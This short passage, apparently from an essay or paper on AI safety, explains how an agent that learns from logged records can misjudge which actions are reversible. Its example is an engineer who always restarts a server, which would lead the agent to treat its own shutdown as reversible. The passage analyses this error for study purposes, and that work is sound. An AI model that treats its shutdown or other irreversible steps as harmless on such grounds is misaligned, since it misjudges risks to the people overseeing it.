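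Records can lead such an agent to overestimate or underestimate what is reversible. If staff always run a backup before a report, the agent may treat the report as irreversible, although nothing stops them from running the backup again afterwards. If the engineer switches the server back on after every shutdown, an agent that learns from the server's log would treat shutdown as reversible, although none of its own actions can reverse it, and it would be wrong as soon as she stopped. The records must also include runs that entered the trap, so they have to come from a simulation or from someone who has already made the mistake.
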